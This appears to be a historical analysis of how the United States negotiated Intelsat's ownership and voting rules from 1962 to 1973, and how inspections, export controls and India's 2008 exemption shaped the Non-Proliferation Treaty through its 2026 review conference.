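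The government also wanted influence in developing countries, many of them newly independent. A network that reached them could spread American culture, counter communism and loosen their ties to former colonial powers. In a study of American strategy and satellites between 1958 and 1972, Grosselin argues that three administrations put collaboration with other countries, especially those emerging from colonial rule, ahead of short-term economic gain. In *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966), President Johnson ordered government agencies to encourage the building of ground stations in less developed countries.

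The most likely alternative was a network owned by AT&T, which ran most American telephone service and carried almost all international calls from the United States. In the summer of 1960, AT&T told the federal regulator it planned a global system. Its engineers were working on medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them, along with expensive ground stations to track them. A geostationary satellite, by contrast, circles the Earth once a day and stays above the same spot, so simpler stations can use it. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve Africa or Asia. The Justice Department worried about monopoly, the State Department wanted the government to oversee talks with foreign states, and the armed forces wanted mobile ground stations.

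The United States could not run a global satellite network alone. A satellite link needs a station at each end, and other governments decided who could build stations on their territory. Satellites also need radio frequencies, which countries divided up in an international body where each had one vote. But the United States could have owned all the satellites and rented channels to foreign telephone companies, and this is the fairest comparison for judging what it gained by sharing ownership.

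### COMSAT

In August 1962 the US Congress passed the *Communications Satellite Act*, which authorised a private, profit-making company to build a global system with other countries. The company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), was formed on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978).

Congress gave AT&T and other communications companies a stake in COMSAT but not control of it. Together they could own up to half the shares and elect six of the fifteen directors, but none could vote for more than three candidates. Other shareholders elected six directors and the President appointed three. The President also supervised COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments. If the Secretary of State advised that service to a country was in the national interest, regulators had to start proceedings to require it. This gave the government a way to get service to countries that a company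 might have ignored.

The United States did not need partners for money or technology. COMSAT raised $200 million from its first sale of shares in June 1964, and investors wanted more shares than it had to sell. It ordered its first satellite before other countries signed any agreement.

### Negotiating from strength

American officials did not expect their advantage to last. The State Department's *Communication Satellites*, a collection of diplomatic records, includes their instructions from February 1964 for a meeting with 22 European governments in Rome. They wrote that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system", while the United States had a monopoly of the rockets and the technology. They expected European governments to ask for a more international organisation later in return for letting COMSAT manage the system at first.

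The European governments had a poor outside option. They considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded their technology was not good enough. American officials thought that Europe would need several years to launch any communications satellite with its own rockets, and many years to compete.

The Europeans could still improve their position by bargaining together. COMSAT wanted separate talks with each country and at first put off setting a date for a joint meeting. The Italian ambassador, Egidio Ortona, replied on the group's behalf that they were determined to negotiate together. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, reported that the British and French saw an enormous political stake in European unity. The Americans gave way and offered to come to Europe in April, but insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

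The United States also invited the Soviet Union to talks, on terms that limited the risk. Moscow accepted in February 1964 after a year of American approaches. Chayes advised waiting until June, when talks with Europe would have advanced far enough "so that the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". In Geneva the Soviet delegation questioned why the Americans based majority control on telephone traffic and gave little weight to television. It also objected that countries joining after the first six months might face worse terms. The Americans answered that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years, and the Soviet Union did not join.

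The United States also came under pressure to change its military plans in order to attract partners. In 1964 the Defense Department hoped to use about half the capacity of COMSAT's satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in such a system. General James O'Connell, the President's telecommunications adviser, warned that the arrangement would make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical and might drive other countries away. By 1967 the United States had a separate military satellite system. Foreign objections were only one argument for it. The chairman of a congressional subcommittee had also attacked the shared plan for causing delays and saving little money.

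### The voting arithmetic

On 20 August 1964 two linked agreements opened for signature in Washington. Governments signed the first, and governments or their chosen telecommunications bodies signed the second, which covered money and contracts. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces both. Each signatory had a quota, which set its share of costs and ownership and its number of votes on the governing committee. A signatory needed a quota of at least 1.5% for its own seat, but signatories with smaller quotas could combine them to share a seat.

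The negotiators based the quotas on estimated international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the annex to the agreement lists 61.0% in both its English and French versions. The difference matters because of the rule for new members. Their original quotas could add up to no more than 17%, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. In the worst case, each founder would therefore keep 83% of its original share:

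61.0 × 0.83 = 50.63

60.1 × 0.83 = 49.88

With a starting share of 61.0%, the United States could not have lost its majority when new members joined, but with 60.1% it could have. The 60.1% figure is probably 61.0% with two digits swapped, because Forethought also reports a guaranteed American minimum of 50.5%, which is impossible with a starting share of 60.1%.

| Votes held by | In the 1964 annex | If newcomers took the full 17% |
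|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The United States could outvote everyone else on ordinary questions, although other members holding at least 8.5 votes had to be present for a meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 votes in 1964. These included the type of satellite, the budget, the charge for using the system and any contract above $500,000.

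This rule gave the United States a veto, because all the other members together had only 39 of the 100 votes. To pass an important decision without it, they needed at least 12.5 votes more than it had, which would have required the American share to fall to 43.75% or below. The limit on newcomers' quotas kept the share well above that.

Under the rule, the United States also needed some European support at first, because Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the 12.5 extra votes. But the Europeans could block a decision only if they stayed almost united, since opponents needed more than 26.5 votes and all the European signatories together had 30.5. If Britain, France or West Germany sided with the United States and its three non-European partners, the remaining Europeans could not stop them.

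Even a united Europe could only delay the most urgent decisions. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. This rule applied to the choice of satellites for basic global coverage, and to budgets, contracts and launches in the first two stages of the system. Britain had 8.4 votes, slightly too few to meet the lower requirement alone.

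New members weakened the European veto much faster than the American one. The requirement of 12.5 extra votes stayed the same, while new countries brought votes that the United States could try to win. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the total, they and the three non-European founders could supply all the extra votes. Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. But the members all knew how a vote would turn out, so unanimity does not mean that they had equal influence.

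### What each side received

As manager, COMSAT proposed the budgets, recommended which satellites to use, chose most contractors and ran the system. The committee set general policy and approved the large contracts, but it usually worked from COMSAT's proposals. Members reimbursed COMSAT's costs in proportion to their quotas and also paid it a fee.

The allies got satellite service, part ownership and a return on their money. Charges for using the satellites had to cover running costs, repay the owners' capital and compensate them for its use. Joining was fairly cheap. The founders based the first contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million, of which the United States would pay $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000. No member had to contribute to spending above that estimate. Each country could own and run its own ground stations, and a government could leave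 on three months' notice if it settled its share of existing commitments.

Members also gained access to technology. Contractors normally had to disclose inventions and technical data from work paid for by Intelsat. Companies in member countries had a royalty-free licence to use them, but only in equipment for Intelsat's own satellites and related facilities, and not in rockets. A French company could learn from an American design, but it could not use the licence to build satellites for a competing European network. Forethought describes the arrangement as free access to all inventions, which overstates what the licence covered.

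The rules on contracts gave European industry even less certainty. Intelsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to try to spread the work among members, in rough proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. European signatories paid 30.5% of the costs but had no right to the same share of the orders.

This gave European governments good grounds for complaint. Their companies had little experience of building communications satellites, and Europe's first flew only in 1974. The companies would struggle to match American bids without more experience, which was hard to gain without contracts. European money also helped pay for work that strengthened their American competitors. However, buying the cheapest and best equipment kept costs down for every member, including developing countries that had no space companies to protect.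 The dispute over who should benefit remained open, and the American government prepared separate position papers on procurement and on inventions for the later renegotiation, both listed in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*.

A promise to renegotiate was probably the allies' most valuable gain. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The new arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a chance to help set general policy. All sides expected Europe to be stronger by then. The United States accepted less influence later in return for speed and control while the members made the first technical choices. It used that control to push successfully for geostationary satellites.

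### Discouraging rivals

The founders had agreed to build a single global system, and the United States could help preserve it because other Western countries depended on American rockets. *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (Rostow, 1967) told government agencies that the United States could refuse satellite technology or launches for uses that conflicted with the single system. Officials would consider requests case by case and did not have to accept a foreign government's account of its plans. This policy left more room for discretion than its first version, from 1965, which Forethought describes as a ban on launching communications satellites from outside Intelsat.

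The same policy affected American help for European rockets. Rostow (1966), in *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization*, said that the United States would help the organization in ways that made its survival more attractive to Europeans, but within the existing limits on communications satellites.

American launch policy made staying outside Intelsat less attractive to European governments. As in the cases Gruber describes, their membership is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied with the terms.

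The Soviet Union, which did not depend on American rockets, proposed its own network in August 1968. Benedict (1968) reported the proposal as a strong challenge to Intelsat. The resulting organisation, Intersputnik, started only in the early 1970s and remained small.

### The renegotiation

The promised conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. Intelsat had grown to 68 member countries, and 63 of them sent delegates, according to COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969).

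American officials had already concluded that they would have to give up a great deal. In October 1967 the United States had proposed requiring two-thirds of the votes for important decisions. It expected to hold more than a third of the votes for at least the next three to five years, which would have let it keep its veto. In October 1968 a group of European governments demanded that the largest investor be unable to block or impose a decision, alone or with one or two other large investors. Doyle and Miller (1968), in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an internal American paper, judged that objections would be too strong for the United States to obtain a permanent veto.

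The officials considered what they might get in exchange for giving up the veto, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for a set number of years. If they had to give it up, they preferred a rule that one or two members could not block a decision over a cut in American votes. Under that rule, the United States would keep its full voting weight when it wanted something passed, and the officials were almost certain that they could find at least two other members unwilling to overrule it on an important matter.

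They were also willing to offer smaller members recognition without much power. They wrote that the proposed assembly of all members would "give the smaller members an increased sense of participation", and they advised giving it whatever would raise its prestige without moving basic decisions away from the main governing body. Another American proposal would have let any five members share a seat on that body, though with no more votes than their investments earned.

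The procedure for the renegotiation further weakened the American position. The United States held more than half the votes inside Intelsat, but its officials planned to cast only one at the conference. A second paper in *INTELSAT Conference Issues* recommended one vote for each government and a two-thirds majority for important decisions. It rejected weighted voting because other members would take it as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat.

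The talks lasted more than two years. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in early 1970, and a working group turned it into a draft. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) came into force on 12 February 1973.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0% at first, never below 50.6% through new members joining | At most 40%, whatever its use of the system |
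| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5, or plus 8.5 after 60 days on some matters | Two-thirds of votes from at least four board members, or all but three board members |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat itself |
| Separate systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Possible after a review by members |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a proposal from reaching two-thirds, but the other members could still pass it if no more than three board members withheld their support. The United States therefore needed at least three allies either to block a decision or to pass one with two-thirds of the votes. These voting rules were almost exactly what the European governments had asked for in 1968. They had offered little in return apart from their continued membership, but the 1964 agreement had promised them a renegotiation, and by then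 the United States needed their agreement to keep the system together.

COMSAT stayed on as manager only for a transition of about six years. American officials had hoped to get it a lasting guarantee in exchange for giving up the veto.

### Rules for separate systems

European governments also wanted room for their own regional satellites. By November 1968, the Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968) had raised one such proposal, among other issues, with the head of the American delegation. The new agreement kept the language of a single system but created a procedure for exceptions. Before setting up a separate international network, members would consult the assembly about whether the network would do Intelsat significant economic harm. The assembly would give its findings as recommendations.

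The United States tried to make those recommendations count for more by linking them to rocket launches. Johnson (1971) explained the plan to COMSAT's president, Joseph Charyk, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*. The United States would promise launches in advance only for proposed regional systems that won the support of two-thirds of the assembly. Johnson saw only the remotest possibility of a proposal reaching two-thirds if the United States opposed it as harmful to Intelsat. American diplomats could thus keep some of the control they were ceding on the board.

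COMSAT directly influenced this policy. It had objected in December 1970 to launching satellites for European regional systems, and Johnson's letter used wording that Charyk had passed to Johnson's office the day before. But the government also wanted European money and technology for the space programme after the Apollo moon landings, and it hoped that Europe would stop developing its own large rockets. Reliable access to launches was part of the American offer to Europe, so the State Department could not simply refuse to launch Europe's satellites, as COMSAT might have preferred. European governments launched their Symphonie satellite on an American rocket in 1974, but in 1979 they launched their own rocket, Ariane.

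### Did the United States gain by sharing?

Forethought argues that a shared system brought the United States major benefits compared with acting alone. Its best evidence is that the American government chose a shared system before anyone pressed it to. Congress committed the country to working with others in August 1962, a month before officials held their first international discussions. The government evidently expected to benefit from having partners, but this does not show that it did.

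The results were good. COMSAT launched the first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, eight months after the agreements opened for signature. The network covered the world in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and Intelsat had almost no international competition for more than a decade. But an American-owned network using the same satellites might have worked as well technically. Forethought also cites the worldwide influence of American media, but that influence had many other causes and might have grown under a different arrangement.

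The threat of an AT&T network does little to explain why the US government agreed to joint ownership in 1964. The government had already stopped AT&T from building the network by creating COMSAT under the 1962 Act, before it offered Britain or France any votes. It could then have told COMSAT to own every satellite and serve developing countries.

The records from early 1964 are more useful because American officials were then comparing joint ownership with rental. They wrote that renting channels to Europeans would be simpler to negotiate and would give the United States the most control, but they also thought the system needed some European participation to be commercially viable. Several European governments had been content to rent, but when Britain showed interest in investing, others again wanted to own part of the system from the start. The United States was willing to discuss this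 as long as it did not delay the project. It gave up some control because it wanted its partners in a single system and they wanted ownership.

Those partners seem to have valued ownership. Doyle and Miller noted that almost every member had asked to increase its share, even though a larger share meant paying more. Small countries in particular wanted more than token membership. A rental contract with COMSAT would probably not have given them this, and the United States could hardly have claimed to be building a system for all nations if it had owned all of it. On this narrower point, Forethought persuasively concludes elsewhere that the United States traded some control for the public-relations benefits of an international organisation.

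The evidence is weaker on whether the United States gained financially. COMSAT had to share profits, technical information and eventually management, and there is no reliable way to calculate what it would have earned as sole owner. The American government cared more about prestige and influence, and it obtained both while keeping its majority and its veto for the first eight and a half years. Most of the drawbacks came later and fell heavily on COMSAT, which in 1979 lost the management role that had given it considerable control over the network.

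## Inspections and nuclear trade under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965 to 2026

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the five countries that had tested them. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text, but the treaty would have achieved little without West Germany, Japan and Italy. These countries had the industry to build nuclear weapons and could refuse to sign, so they had to get something in return for agreeing not to build them.

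### The exchange

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet this definition. The promises below come from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
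|---|---|---|
| I | The five | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states to get them |
| II | All other members | Not to make, receive or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | To accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
| III | Everyone | To export nuclear material and specialised equipment to those other states only under safeguards |
| IV | Everyone | To share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses as fully as possible |
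| V | Everyone | To make any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, cheaply available |
| VI | Everyone | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

States without nuclear weapons made a precise promise, and inspectors would check that they kept it. The disarmament promise in Article VI has no deadline and doesn't specify which weapons to cut. Romania and Yugoslavia asked for a firmer commitment in 1968. American officials replied that the treaty could not include specific measures because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which ones to include, according to a secret history of the talks by the U.S. Department of State.

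Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* that AI agreements could attract members much as Article IV does with peaceful technology. No country ever used the service offered under Article V.

The treaty is very hard to amend. A majority of members must approve any change, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board at the time. The near-permanent board seats that the leading nuclear countries won in 1956 therefore also give them a veto over amendments.

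### Trade secrets and reactor sales

The industrial states complained most about Article III because inspectors would visit their nuclear plants but not those of their American, British, Soviet or French competitors. In November 1967, Japanese officials told visiting American experts that they had no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons, but that it would be completely unbearable if the treaty obstructed their research and development. They also said Japanese industry worried about industrial espionage. A foreign inspector might learn how a new plant worked, and inspections might interrupt production.

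Italy's objections were partly commercial. Roberto Gaja, a senior foreign ministry official, feared that France would escape inspection and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. He also argued that the Italian constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. The West German government feared that the treaty would freeze the IAEA's existing inspection rules, which it disliked because they covered whole facilities as well as the material inside them.

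American officials thought these fears were exaggerated. They doubted that investors would move to France and said American companies had found IAEA inspections quite satisfactory. Japan had already placed its nuclear activities under the agency's safeguards voluntarily, so the treaty would have changed less there than Japanese industry suggested. But the complaint about competition applied even if inspections were only a small burden, because a manufacturer that has to admit inspectors is at a disadvantage against a rival that does not.

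### The offers of December 1967

The United States and Britain responded by offering to accept inspections that the treaty did not require of them. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that once treaty safeguards applied, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". The N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* reported that the offer covered private as well as government plants. It therefore included the companies that competed with German and Japanese manufacturers. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

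The allies had wanted such an offer. At a NATO meeting in September, Canada had said it would reconsider its objection to unequal inspections if the Americans and British publicly agreed to accept inspections. West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, called Johnson's announcement a significant step towards equality. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger sent Johnson a cordial letter welcoming it, and then indicated that the letter replaced a German note of 21 November, which American officials had read as an attempt to keep IAEA inspectors out of the European Community altogether. That replacement is the clearest sign in the American records that the offer changed an ally's position. But on 6 December West Germany was still asking for further assurances, and Italy had reservations about every draft of Article III.

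The offers placed little burden on the United States and Britain in practice. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, finds that the IAEA has carried out very few inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states. All five eventually signed voluntary agreements with the agency, but those of the Soviet Union, France and China were narrower than Johnson's pledge. The agency had little reason to spend scarce money checking whether a country with nuclear weapons was making more. A 1996 American estimate found that inspecting all nuclear material in the five states, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year. The agency was then doing 8,200 in total.

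Since so few inspections followed, the offers did little to equalise the burden on competing firms. They mattered more politically, because governments in Bonn and Rome could tell their parliaments that the Americans had accepted the same principle.

### A role for Euratom

West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, whose membership the treaty needed, were already inspected by the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), to which France also belonged. Euratom legally owned the nuclear material used for peaceful purposes in its member countries. Its members wanted the IAEA to verify that Euratom's inspections worked, without replacing them. The Soviet government called this "self-inspection", and it was especially unwilling to let West Germany's partners vouch for West Germany.

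The United States and the Soviet Union spent the autumn of 1967 arguing over a few phrases in Article III. The final wording doesn't mention Euratom, but it lets states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", and both superpowers understood that this allowed Euratom to negotiate for its members. British diplomats saw an advantage in leaving the text vague, because Moscow could tolerate an interpretation that it would never have accepted in writing, and Euratom's potential supporters had a majority on the IAEA board, which would approve the final arrangement.

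European governments kept some leverage by delaying ratification until Euratom and the agency had reached a satisfactory safeguards agreement. The United States also had leverage because it supplied Euratom's nuclear fuel, and Article III would forbid exports to non-nuclear states without safeguards. Belgium asked what would happen to its fuel if the talks failed. In early 1968 some American officials wanted a letter on future supplies to mention the expected agreement. Secretary of State Dean Rusk left it out after the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that mentioning it would make European support for the treaty less likely.

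### The 1971 model agreement

The treaty bars inspections from hampering members' economic development, but leaves the details to later agreements. A committee open to all IAEA members wrote a model agreement, which the agency's board approved in 1971. The model met many of the industrial states' demands.

Under the model, each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency checks them. Inspectors on routine visits can go only to "strategic points", places agreed in advance where they can measure or monitor the flow of material. A government can ask inspectors to study sensitive designs on its own premises, so that no copies leave the country. It can also limit inspectors to measuring what enters and leaves a commercially secret process, and it can reject individual inspectors.

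The model also limits the amount of routine inspection. An ordinary reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For plants handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the limit is

30 × √E inspector-days a year, or 450 if that is higher,

where E is the amount of material in the plant or passing through it each year, whichever is greater. For plutonium, E is simply its weight in kilograms. A plant handling 900 kilograms of plutonium a year could therefore receive 30 × 30 = 900 inspector-days. A plant handling four times as much could receive only 1,800, or twice as many. For a large manufacturer, the maximum burden per kilogram falls as production grows.

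These limits made the system worse at finding secret programmes. In December 1967, the American official Philip Farley pointed out that safeguards on declared facilities would be ineffective against hidden work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA board approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to sign it.

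### Did the concessions work?

The ratification dates suggest that the inspection terms mattered.

| State | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | August 1968 | January 1970 |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | August 1968 | 2 May 1975 |
| Italy | January 1969 | 2 May 1975 |
| West Germany | November 1969 | 2 May 1975 |
| Japan | February 1970 | 8 June 1976 |

The treaty came into force in March 1970 without Japan or Euratom's five non-nuclear members. Euratom and its non-nuclear members signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, and the five that had been waiting for it ratified the treaty together two years later. Japan had insisted on inspection terms no worse than Euratom's, and it ratified after reaching a preliminary understanding on such terms in 1975. Belgium and the Netherlands showed little interest in building a bomb, yet both took almost seven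 years to ratify after signing. The Euratom negotiations explain that delay better than doubts about giving up nuclear weapons. The five ratified when they did because the first conference to review the treaty opened three days later.

A rival explanation is that West Germany, Italy and Japan could do without nuclear weapons because the United States had promised to defend them. An earlier part of the U.S. Department of State's history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, supports this view. In 1964 the West German foreign minister said that his country could renounce nuclear weapons only after NATO created a jointly owned nuclear force. That force was never created, but the United States interpreted the treaty as allowing it to keep nuclear weapons on allied territory and consult allies about their use. Rusk told a leading West German politician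 that there would be no treaty if the Soviets rejected the American interpretations.

In February 1968 West Germany also asked for a presidential declaration that American forces would stay ready to defend Europe for as long as the allies needed them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would last at least 25 years, but NATO members would be free to leave the alliance from 1969. American officials offered to reaffirm their NATO commitments and said that a fundamental change in the alliance would justify leaving the treaty, but the Germans wanted more. When West Germany ratified, it declared its understanding that NATO would continue to ensure its security. In August 1975, ten months before Japan ratified, President Gerald Ford gave it a similar assurance by reaffirming the American commitment to defend it against nuclear as well as conventional attack.

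The US arms control agency wrote in December 1967 that most of the trouble with allies came from Articles I and II, which cover the weapons, not from inspections. But it was arguing against a proposal to replace the inspection article with a vague statement of support for safeguards, so it had a reason to play down the trouble the article was causing.

Alliances probably explain why these countries were willing to give up the option of building a bomb, and the inspection concessions help explain when they joined and on what terms. Protection alone cannot explain the timing, because the United States had been defending all three since the 1950s. An alliance was not always necessary, since Sweden was neutral and had seriously considered building a bomb, yet was among the first to ratify. Domestic politics also mattered. West Germany signed a month after Brandt, whose party supported the treaty,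 became chancellor. Italy and West Germany were also offered more than inspection terms. Both gained designated seats on the IAEA board in 1973, after the expansion that Mayhew traces to negotiations between 1968 and 1970.

### Common limits for exporters

India's first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, showed the limits of controls on trade. India had not signed the treaty, and it made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for their nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978.

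The exporters needed a separate group partly because France did not join the treaty until 1992. Under the group's guidelines, members should export listed equipment and materials only under safeguards, and should show restraint in selling technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, which can produce material for bombs. The group resembles a cartel because its members agree not to compete by offering easier conditions, though it does not fix prices.

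Exporting firms can gain from such limits. Suppose two firms compete for an order that will bring a profit of 100, and the buyer prefers to avoid inspection. If both firms set the same conditions, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected profit of 50. A sale without inspection by either firm costs both firms 15 each, because it raises the risk of a public reaction against the whole industry. The table shows the first firm's expected profit.

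| | Rival requires inspection | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| First firm requires inspection | 50 | −15 |
| First firm does not | 85 | 35 |

Each firm does better by dropping the requirement, whatever its rival does. So both drop it and get 35 each, although each would have got 50 if both had kept it. A reliable agreement between their governments protects a careful firm from losing its customers to a less careful one.

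In 1975, the American company Westinghouse wanted to sell reactors to Brazil, but the US government would not let it include enrichment or plutonium technology. A West German company offered reactors with both technologies and won the order. By 1977, under American pressure, France and West Germany had both announced that they would approve no more exports of plutonium-extraction plants.

Some firms lost profitable sales because of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export limits. Many developing countries objected that a closed group of exporters was taking back the access to technology that Article IV had promised. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group tightened its rules. A country without recognised nuclear-weapon status now had to accept inspection of all its nuclear material before it could buy reactors or fuel from members.

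### India's exemption in 2008

India had refused to sign the treaty mainly because of security concerns, not trade secrets. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of its atomic energy commission, told the American ambassador in 1968 that the treaty would let the existing nuclear powers keep building up their arsenals. He also complained that it would leave China free to do the same without assuring India of support against a Chinese attack. The United States and the Soviet Union promised India and other states that they would seek help from the Security Council if those states suffered a nuclear attack. India showed no interest in the promise, and American officials acknowledged among themselves that it created no new commitments. The officials expected India to sign once it realised how isolated it was.

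India never signed the treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The 1992 export rule kept it out of most nuclear trade, and by 2008 a uranium shortage had cut its reactors' output to roughly half of capacity. But India was becoming a large economy and a possible American partner against China. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to reopen nuclear trade with India.

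India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme. It would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, either running or under construction, under permanent IAEA safeguards by 2014. Six of these already had safeguards or were due to have them under earlier supply contracts, so the deal added eight. India also promised to

- continue the halt to nuclear testing that it had declared in 1998
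- sign an agreement giving inspectors wider access to its civilian programme
- follow the suppliers' export guidelines and not spread enrichment or plutonium technology
- support talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

In return, India could buy reactors and fuel for its civilian plants while keeping its weapons. Eight power reactors and its experimental fast reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, remained outside safeguards. India alone would decide whether future reactors were civilian or military.

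The exemption needed the agreement of all 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, and a first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. India then publicly repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, and after heavy American lobbying the group approved the exemption on 6 September. Some members had wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested again, but the final text provides only for members to meet and consult.

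Critics objected that the exemption rewarded India for staying out of the treaty. West Germany, Japan and others had given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, but India obtained similar access to nuclear trade without doing either. Imported fuel could also help India's weapons programme by freeing its own uranium for military use. Other governments might conclude that a country could eventually get better terms by staying out and becoming important enough than by joining.

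Supporters, including the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied that three decades of exclusion had not persuaded India to disarm and that more exclusion would not either. They argued that the realistic alternative was an India with just as many weapons and fewer inspections. They added that India had not passed weapons technology to other countries and could now help enforce export rules.

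The supporters were probably right about what India would do, and the deal brought more reactors under inspection. But India had stopped testing ten years earlier, so the exemption mainly gave it more to lose by starting again. The critics' strongest point is about the exemption's effect on other countries. No treaty member has left because of it, but Pakistan has demanded the same treatment without success. China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which it says is allowed under a contract that predates its membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India still does not belong to the group, partly because China insists that members must have signed the treaty.

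American companies gained less than their government had hoped. In 2010 India passed a law that could make suppliers pay for accidents, which discouraged the American companies from selling reactors there. Russia and several uranium exporters benefited sooner.

### The 2026 review conference

Members review the treaty roughly every five years, and the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed statement. The immediate dispute concerned Iran, whose nuclear facilities the United States and Israel had attacked. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a paragraph saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected to the removal of language condemning the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw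 no way to resolve the dispute and did not submit the final draft for adoption.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, treats the conference's failure as a deadlock over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that Iran was the main cause, but argues that the conference might have failed over another dispute anyway and that the five nuclear-weapon states had resisted serious talks on disarmament.

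The successive drafts are better evidence about disarmament than the final deadlock. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their other quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on their arsenals. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), later drafts dropped or weakened language on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of larger and more modern arsenals, and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which had expired in February. The final draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks, so the five would have promised very little even if every government had accepted it.

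The nuclear powers can cite a large fall in the number of nuclear warheads worldwide, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. This was mostly because of American and Russian cuts around and after the end of the Cold War. But China is now expanding its arsenal quickly, and France has announced an increase. In New York the United States proposed talks among all five powers, and China replied that the countries with the largest arsenals should go first.

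States without nuclear weapons have few ways to enforce the promises made to them in the exchange. They gave up their best opportunity in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended and a majority could have renewed it for a limited period, perhaps with conditions. Instead, they extended it indefinitely in return for stronger reviews and new disarmament pledges. In 2026, negotiators removed a sentence from an early draft that said indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. A majority did stop the United States from deleting support for the treaty banning nuclear tests from the text.

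Any member can leave on three months' notice, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the five nuclear-weapon states against assuming that others would keep their promises whatever the five did. But most members have no wish to build nuclear weapons and would gain nothing by leaving. For those that could build them, losing an ally's protection would probably be a stronger reason to reconsider than another failed conference. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) found that six months after the New York meeting, members were still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. They will hold the next review conference in 2031.

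## Leaving Intelsat, staying in the radio-spectrum system, 1973 to 2026

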